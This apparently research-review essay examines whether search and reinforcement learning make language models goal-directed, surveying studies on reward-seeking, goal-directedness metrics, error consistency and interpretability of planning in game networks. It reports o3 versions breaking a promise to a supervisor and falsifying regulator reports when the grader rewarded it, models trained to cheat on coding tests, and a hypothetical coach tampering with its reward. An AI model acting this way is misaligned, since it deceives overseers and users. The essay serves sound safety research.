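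Among systems from 2026, KARL uses a separate value model while the agent is running, whereas TreeFlex leaves the search to the language model. Value models and trees are still in use, but a model can learn to explore and backtrack without either.

### How habits spread when they earn reward

Language models may have learned much of their checking and backtracking before outcome training. People check their work in much of the text that a model learns from, so the model probably does so occasionally before any reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this view with experiments in which reinforcement learning could teach a model which strategies from its original training data to use for different problems. Choosing the right strategy was sometimes more important than getting better at one.

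Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of change with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, $w$ is how strongly selection favors an answer, and bars denote averages. Suppose a model checks its work in 30% of its answers. Answers with checking are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the overall success rate is 46%. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share that include checking rises by $0.042/0.46$, or about 9 percentage points, to 39%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 76% after five rounds of training and 96% after ten.

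In this calculation, checking spreads because it correlates with reward, whether or not the model wants correct answers. Any other trait that correlates with reward also spreads, including one that developers never intended to encourage. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. For example, a confident tone would spread if answers written in that tone were more often correct, even if the tone did nothing to make them correct. Soubki and colleagues' equation closely tracked the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO.

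What an AI system learns to pursue may likewise depend on what stood out during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behavior, as in the maze where every door was red.

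### Siding with the grader

A model trained to search on request takes its objective from each new task, such as reaching the number 23 or solving an equation. This training makes it more goal-directed within a task, but doesn't give it a goal of its own that lasts from one task to another. Reward is an obvious candidate for such a goal, since every training task reinforces doing what the grader rewards.

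Pursuing reward is hard to distinguish from doing the task well, because the two usually call for the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents (news articles, memos, training manuals) stating, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system following either preference. If the first copy uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's.

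This is close to the test that would show whether the model that learned to write one empty sentence had a goal or just a habit. It also follows Dennett in treating beliefs and goals together, since changing only a belief shows which goal that belief was serving.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three coding-style questions and every pairing among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the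 documents in general.

The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
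|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it didn't. A developer who tested it only in the first situation would have concluded that training had made it more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

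To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, and the method mostly identified the right one. They also applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between two ways of writing a list in code, the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b already followed the grader's preference, with an average gap of 33 percentage points. The gap was 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

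The upward trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but did not find the effect. The two models may have had different kinds or amounts of training. The method may also have failed to detect reward-seeking in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that on a new model, one can't easily tell an absence of reward-seeking from a poor setup. For now, the safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning can, but may not always, make a model more reward-seeking.

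Højmark and colleagues compared the effects of more and less reinforcement learning. They did not compare models trained with and without a value network or tree search, so their findings can't show whether either makes a model more likely to seek reward.

### Varied training and general strategies

If reward-seeking does increase during training, the reason might be that it works in every environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by a team led by Teun van der Weij, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

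Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 attempts in which to improve. With 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. A strategy that works on every kind can improve over all 10,000 attempts in either case. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about search has the same structure. More varied tasks leave less training for each specialized rule, but no less for general methods. Varied training should therefore encourage both search and reward-seeking, and a system could develop both without one causing the other.

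*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same idea, uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking comes to dominate. The simulated model can approach each task either by thinking about what earns reward or by using a skill specific to the task, and it gets better at whichever it uses more. With a single kind of task, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful or improves faster. More kinds of task favor reward-seeking further, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. Enough variety can make up for the model rarely thinking about reward at first. In the simulations, the variety needed grew as a power of how rare such thinking initially was.

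The toy model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that thinks about reward, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. A reader raised the related problem that someone who knows exactly what the grader wants still has to be able to write the program. If thinking about reward always depends on the specific skill, training might do better to improve that skill without adding the extra thought. Training on varied tasks favors general strategies, but it doesn't determine which ones. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of checking one's work, and perhaps of trying to understand what the user wants.

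Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to models that seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. Such a model needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward when doing so no longer serves the goal. If this reasoning never affects what the model does in training, it may disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. By that argument, a model is less likely to have a hidden long-term goal than to seek whatever training selects for, for its own sake.

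A commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguished whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the reward process as something it can influence. For example, an AI health coach might be rewarded based on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. It might plan far ahead to make the user exercise, by force if necessary, without ever considering the reward signal. Or it might stumble on a way to tamper with the signal, earn more reward, and gradually learn to tamper more, without any planning. Adding search to a language model is directly relevant to whether it plans ahead, but whether it treats the reward process as something it can influence depends on what it has learned to value.

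## Tests of behaviour

The most direct test would be to run the same language model with and without a learned value function and search, and measure how strongly each version pursues a goal. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have often compared systems with and without search, but they measured how often the systems succeeded, which depends on ability as well as goals, so the behavioural evidence is indirect.

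*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing whether search increases goal-directedness. The language model GPT-OSS-120B played in a game tournament at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, its written reasoning contained larger search trees and it won more games, although its weights were the same. The extra reasoning improved its play, but may not have made it more goal-directed.

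### Abilities a model has but doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses towards a goal it has been given. For a task with return $R$, they define the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ with relevant abilities $c$ as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

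Here $\pi_0$ acts at random, and the maximum is over all policies with the same abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, so a careful model will measure repeatedly and take the average. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that carefully.

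Two blocks chosen at random from a set of four have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have a combined height of 17 cm. Suppose that a model's measuring ability would allow towers of 16.8 cm, but its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) = 0.67$. Another model might measure so badly, even when measuring is its only task, that 16.2 cm is the best it could achieve. If its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores 1. The first model scores lower for towers of the same height because it doesn't fully use its measuring ability.

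In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A third task also requires building the towers, while the program replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all these demands. Each task has separate tests of the skills it requires, such as listing the possible arrangements or building a given one.

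Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to measure the blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

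Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness because they built towers about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the others at the third task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

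Models getting worse as a conversation gets longer doesn't fully explain the shortfall. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the same work themselves.

The measure assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks and understands how they fit together. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, it could skip measurements because it is pursuing those goals instead. A low score is therefore evidence that the model pursues the given goal weakly, but not that it has no goals.

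### The missing comparison

Everitt and colleagues tested only models without external search, but they suggest trying tree-of-thought, which searches over written reasoning steps. Their measure of goal-directedness would suit that experiment, provided that researchers also repeat the separate ability tests with search turned on. Otherwise they would mistake any gain in ability for an increase in goal-directedness.

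The model that builds towers of 16.2 cm when it could build 16.8 cm has a goal-directedness score of 0.67. If search raises its actual towers to 16.8 cm and its best possible towers to 16.9 cm, the score rises to $1.8/1.9 = 0.95$. If search instead raises the actual towers to only 16.3 cm, with the same best possible height, the score is $1.3/1.9 = 0.68$, because the system builds taller towers but uses about the same share of its ability as before.

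There is little evidence about which of these to expect. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bellos and colleagues, in which step-by-step reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance on goal-oriented tasks. Tree-of-thought was even less effective on altered versions of the tasks. That study also measured success, and it used models that are now old.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

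A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, while a system with no stable goal might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's average squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If a model answers 9 and 13 equally often, its average answer is off by 1, which adds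 1 to the squared error, and the variance adds 4, so its error-incoherence is $4/5 = 0.8$.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about the models' attitudes to safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The models also tried to repair real software (SWE-bench), where the error depended on which of a program's tests still failed. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

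On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly less consistent, although the two were about equally accurate. Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

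On easy MMLU questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or got worse as model size increased, but the trend was noisy.

Averaging had a much clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of $E$ answers, with $E$ up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts, so the remaining errors were more consistent.

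Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, with both written as digits. Each network then had to take every step using its own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

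The paper compares this to training a mesa-optimizer, although the networks may have learned only an amortized map from positions to steps. Even so, the experiment shows that a system can aim at the right target on average and still wander on the way.

### What "incoherent" means, and other disputes

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this definition has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost always right, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. The definition also counts a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent. A very capable AI could therefore pursue a harmful goal effectively and still score as incoherent because its rare mistakes were random.

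In a reply, the research team accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The team proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

The post also distinguishes a lack of ability from a tendency to pursue something else. When a small network that imitates an optimizer ends up far from the lowest point, it has failed to get there rather than pursued another target. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned something false rather than acquired a goal of being wrong. Bias includes every kind of consistent mistake, not just consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

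The post cites another model family, Gemma 3, in which larger models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions.

Another critic questions the comparison between short and long attempts. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can be found for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whatever model was answering. Splitting the attempts at each question into short and long doesn't rule this out. The link between length and inconsistency is still real, but it may be weak evidence of how long reasoning affects a model.

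Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, so it can't measure open-ended or hidden goals. They also did not investigate why longer reasoning is associated with less consistent errors. Their general explanation is that a language model is not naturally an optimizer, and that making it act like one takes considerable effort. The reply in the LessWrong post is that AI companies are making that effort. The argument is even weaker for outside search, because programmers write the optimizer themselves and don't need training to produce it.

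### From averaging to search

If search corrects mistakes as averaging does, the remaining failures should be more consistent. Hägele and colleagues did not test search guided by a value model. Selection by a value model can remove bias or add to it, whereas averaging does not change it.

Suppose a model faces ten questions with two answers each, and answers each correctly 60% of the time. A value model scores the right answer higher on nine of the questions and the wrong answer higher on the tenth. The error is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the system assigns to the right answer. If the system chooses a single answer, this probability is 1 when the choice is right and 0 when it is wrong.

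| Method | Average error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of 4 answers | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Best of 4 by score | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Average of 16 answers | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Best of 16 by score | 0.10 | under 0.001 |

When the value model selects from 16 candidates, the system makes almost no errors on nine of the ten questions. On the tenth, it is wrong more than 99.9% of the time, although the language model alone was right more often than not. The complete system is more accurate overall than the language model alone, but its remaining errors are almost perfectly consistent because they all come from the value model. This is another example of over-optimization.

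Hägele and colleagues raise a similar concern about training. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They expect the first to shrink as models improve, which would leave the second as the main source of error wherever developers have specified the objective badly. A flawed value model is an example of a badly specified objective.

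The table is based on the assumption that the value model makes the same mistake every time. If its scores vary between runs, the system's errors will vary too. Small mistakes also have more opportunities to build up in long searches.

In the real world, a system often can't try again. It can draft sixteen answers to an exam question and submit one, but it can't send sixteen versions of an email and keep the one that got the best reply. Hägele and colleagues make this point about averaging. A value model can still compare emails before the system sends any, but each action changes the situation for every later choice, and two attempts at the same task may have less and less in common. Search should therefore make failures less consistent in the real world than on exam questions, or at least do less to make them consistent.

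### Four changes that would locate a goal

Consistent behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has a goal, since a program that only looks up stored moves is perfectly consistent. Changing one part of the system at a time is more informative. The table below compares three explanations of the system's behaviour. The goal may be in the outer loop, with the value model's score as the objective and the language model only supplying candidates. The language model, or policy, may have its own goal and propose candidates chosen to serve it. Or the system may mostly repeat well-trained habits, with the search making little difference.

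| Change | Goal in the outer loop | Policy has its own goal | Only habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the value model | Choices follow the new scores; candidates stay the same | Candidates still serve the policy's goal, and adapt if the new scorer gets in the way | Candidates and choices barely change |
| Change the search budget | More search means stronger pursuit of the score | The policy's goal is already visible with a single candidate | More search changes little |
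| Block the usual route | The system finds another route with search, but not without | The policy finds another route by itself | The system repeats the blocked step or gives up |
| Remove the search | Pursuit of the score falls to the policy's own level | The policy keeps pursuing its goal, even in new situations | Familiar behavior continues; new situations cause failure |

Mixed results are likely. A system that combines a habitual policy with a search loop that optimises a score would match the first column when the search is on and the last column when it is off.

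One test is to swap the value model for another. The new model has to favour something clearly different, such as short answers instead of thorough ones, because two value models often share the same errors. The policy also has to receive information about the change, or the test can't distinguish a goal from a habit.

Using the prompt to tell a model about the change may not work. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose whatever they thought the test was looking for. This is one reason they used fine-tuning instead to change what models believed about their graders. In their early experiments, they changed a model's belief about only one party at a time, and the model drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style, inferred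 that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The measured shift was about the same whichever party the documents described, so it could not show whom the model was trying to please. The researchers solved this by putting two parties in direct conflict. A swap of value models needs the same kind of conflict between the old standard and the new one.

**Changing the budget.** Suppose the policy proposes option X 90% of the time and option Y 10% of the time, and the value model prefers Y. If the policy takes no account of the search, the chance that best-of-$n$ selects Y is

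$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 10% for one candidate, 34% for 4, 81% for 16 and 99.9% for 64. A policy with a habit of proposing X will follow this curve. So will a policy that wants X but doesn't know about the selection. A policy that wants X and does know has a reason to stop proposing Y, or to present X in a way that earns a higher score. The system would then select Y less often than the formula predicts. Researchers can work out the curve from the policy's behavior with a single candidate, and any large shortfall would be evidence that the policy is working against the search.

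More search also uses more computation, so the system without search should write the same amount of text and choose among its attempts at random or by vote.

**Blocking the route.** If a shopping agent always uses the search bar, researchers could disable the bar and see whether the agent browses the categories instead. The detour should be no harder than the original route, or the test will measure skill. Arghal and colleagues took this precaution in their grid world by changing the layout but not the difficulty. The obstacle should also be unfamiliar, since a model may have learned a standard response to common ones.

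Persistence is weaker evidence of goal-directedness than a change of method. Everitt and colleagues asked models to rebuild a tower that kept falling down, and the models that tried hardest were mostly those that had shown high goal-directedness on the main tasks. In the measuring task, however, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so counting their measurements would have made them look determined.

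The effect of turning off search depends on how the policy was trained. A policy trained on answers found by search may behave much the same without it. The full experiment therefore needs two policies, one trained with search and one without, each tested with search on and off. Even then, behaviour that persists without search could come from a goal the policy has adopted or a habit it has copied.

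### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a standard test, *outcome devaluation*, for telling goal-directed actions from habits. They train a person or animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the behavior stops. A goal-directed action should stop because it no longer serves its purpose, while a habit continues because the situation that triggers it is still there. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to earn rewards as well as healthy people did, but were more likely to keep responding for rewards they had been told were now worthless.

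Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the devaluation test for AI agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly to earn a reward, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents it no longer has value. The agents get no feedback during the final test, so they can't learn from it. If extensive practice creates habits, only the copy that trained for longer should keep acting to earn the reward.

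This test can separate the policy from the value model in a language model with search. For example, a shopping agent might learn to collect discount vouchers and then read that all vouchers have expired. If the language model alone stops collecting them, its behaviour depended on what they were worth. But if the value model still scores vouchers highly, the complete system will keep collecting them whenever the language model proposes it.

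In this situation the value model behaves like a habit. It stores how well things went in the past, so a shallow search that relies on it will keep choosing actions that no longer serve their purpose. The same system has a high MEG for the value model's score, so a search loop can be strongly goal-directed toward its score while failing the psychologists' test for the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. A deeper search could avoid this failure if it reached the point where the system tries to use a voucher and found evidence there that the voucher was worthless.

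Language models are trained on many descriptions of people who change their plans when a reward loses its value, so a model that stops pursuing such a reward may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing for this with a "told copy", which is the same model before the training being studied, with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none of those on models trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test.

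They also warn that simple tasks like these can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. Their own proposal therefore relies mainly on switching off part of the network.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure of this kind can be objective. They think such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system researchers apply it to. Several of their arguments use the mouse-and-cheese example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG.

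If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and an observer can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. MEG is zero for both. If the mouse is near a black hole and will fall in whichever way it goes, its movements are no evidence of whether it wanted to fall in. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues might help with such cases, since it takes account of what an agent is able to do. But the formula used in that method divides zero by zero if every policy gets the same return. It is better to test systems where their choices affect the outcome, and to treat a score of zero anywhere else as an absence of evidence.

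A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. No finite set of observations can exclude every alternative. The four changes above are meant only to separate particular goals that predict different choices, such as a correct answer and a high score. Goals that lead to the same choices in every test remain indistinguishable, though they could still lead to different choices in an untested situation. Researchers can at least start by testing for the differences that would do the most harm.

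Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the usual measures assume a single agent. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because the user responds to everything the system writes. Those responses make the ideal policy hard to compute, and both MEG and Everitt and colleagues' formula need something like an ideal policy for comparison.

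Researchers can test a component's effect by swapping or removing it, running both versions of the system with the same simulated users, and comparing what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations, where researchers can observe features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

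Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim seems right about individual scores. MEG, for example, can change greatly depending on which options researchers count. Comparing two versions of a system using the same options and candidate goals makes the result less arbitrary, but a different set of options or goals could still change the size of the difference, or even its direction. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For a search experiment, that means reporting the goal tested, the options counted, and whether the result holds when either changes.

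## Evidence from inside the network

A system that compares options and one that repeats trained habits can make the same choices in every test anyone thinks to run. Interpretability researchers can look for the comparison itself. Four findings together would show that a network contains an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense:

- It represents possible futures, such as the chess position after a move it hasn't played.
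- It evaluates them, so that something in its activations rates one future above another.
- The evaluation causes the choice.
- Changing the evaluation redirects the network's behavior sensibly, including in situations unlike its training.

A network might represent only the future it is already heading for, and no alternatives. It might also rate futures accurately while another part determines its behavior. An edit that changes behavior may have broken something, so the change counts as evidence only if the new behavior makes sense.

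Researchers have found that some game-playing networks represent possible future play, and that these representations influence which move the network chooses. The evidence that any part of these networks evaluates those futures is much weaker. No one has yet shown that a language model represents possible futures, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to choose what to do.

### Reading activations and changing them

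Each layer of a network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as the location of a maze's exit. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. Researchers often repeat the test on the same network with random weights to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself.

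Even then, the rest of the network may not use the information. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. They can also shift the activations in the direction that a probe associates with a particular answer.

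Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, show that information a probe can read from a network's activations can have little effect on what the network does. They trained probes to predict four things about the network's future play, then edited the activations to change each probe's output. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

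| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Where the boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Where the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was usually right, but changing its answer almost never changed what the network did. Either the network acts on other information, or the edit missed some of the information it uses. A low number in the last column is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

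### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned to play by reinforcement learning, with no search program and no built-in model of what each move does. They update a memory several times before each move. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the policy and value function share the same network body, so training included a learned value function but no search.

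Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan matched its eventual moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the same stage that the probes became able to decode its plans.

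To test whether these plans affected the player's moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path. They edited the activations to mark the short path as unused and to point the player towards the long one. The player then took the long path and solved the level 90–99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for edits in random directions. Edits meant to send a box the long way round worked 56–81% of the time.

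These experiments show that the network represents futures and acts on them. But the researchers edited the network's plan, not a rating of it, so the experiments don't show how the network normally chooses between plans. Bush and colleagues' only evidence that it evaluates plans comes from examples, such as one in which the network began with an appealing route, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

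Taufeeque and colleagues looked directly for signs that the network evaluates plans and found none. On hard levels, the box probe could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, so the plans were long. But a probe for each plan's value failed, and the researchers saw no sign that the network holds several plans at once or compares them. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. It may instead keep improving one plan by rules of thumb.

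The network did have some habits that look goal-directed. When the researchers forced a bad plan on it and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed that. It also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues think it had learned in training to delay so it could do more computation.

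In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of the mechanism. They found that the network stores its planned moves in particular parts of its memory and that its learned weights extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that the network can extend another route instead.

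This is a kind of evaluation, since a blocked route gets a negative mark that changes the plan, but it only separates blocked routes from open ones. The network's objective seems to lie in the procedure, which grows routes from the targets. The objective isn't stored as a separate score. The network could be rated as strongly directed at filling the targets on a behavioral measure such as MEG, although it fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer only loosely.

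### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Training pushed the network's policy towards the moves that the search favored, and the policy shares most of the network with a value function. Leela is a useful case because this arrangement might be expected to teach a network to search internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network alone, with the outside search turned off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, which looks like a plain loss unless the player sees that Black has to take it with a pawn and that White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

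Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They changed each position slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's processing of the original. In a middle layer, patching the square where the player's next move after the first would land (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the change to the board, patching the most sensitive other square would on average have reduced it only to about 37%.

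"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also reports a single connection that carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero hurt the network's play more than removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. A probe could predict the player's next move after the first with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

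So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they say it would have to do for this to count as search. Cruz (2025) later found, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. Cruz also gives evidence that the network considers several lines.

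Jenner and colleagues point out that the chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues is similar in design and strength to the one they studied, so it may also look ahead internally. If it does, its grandmaster-level play without outside search is weaker evidence for pure pattern recognition than it first appears.

### When habits override look-ahead

Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the last layers replaced it with a losing or weaker one. About half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

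The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of them, the player's next move was again readable and influenced the probability of the correct move. In the last layers, the network shifted toward safer moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move.

To test this explanation, the researchers found the direction in the activations that made the network favor moves reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the best setting let the network solve 519 that it had missed before, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved.

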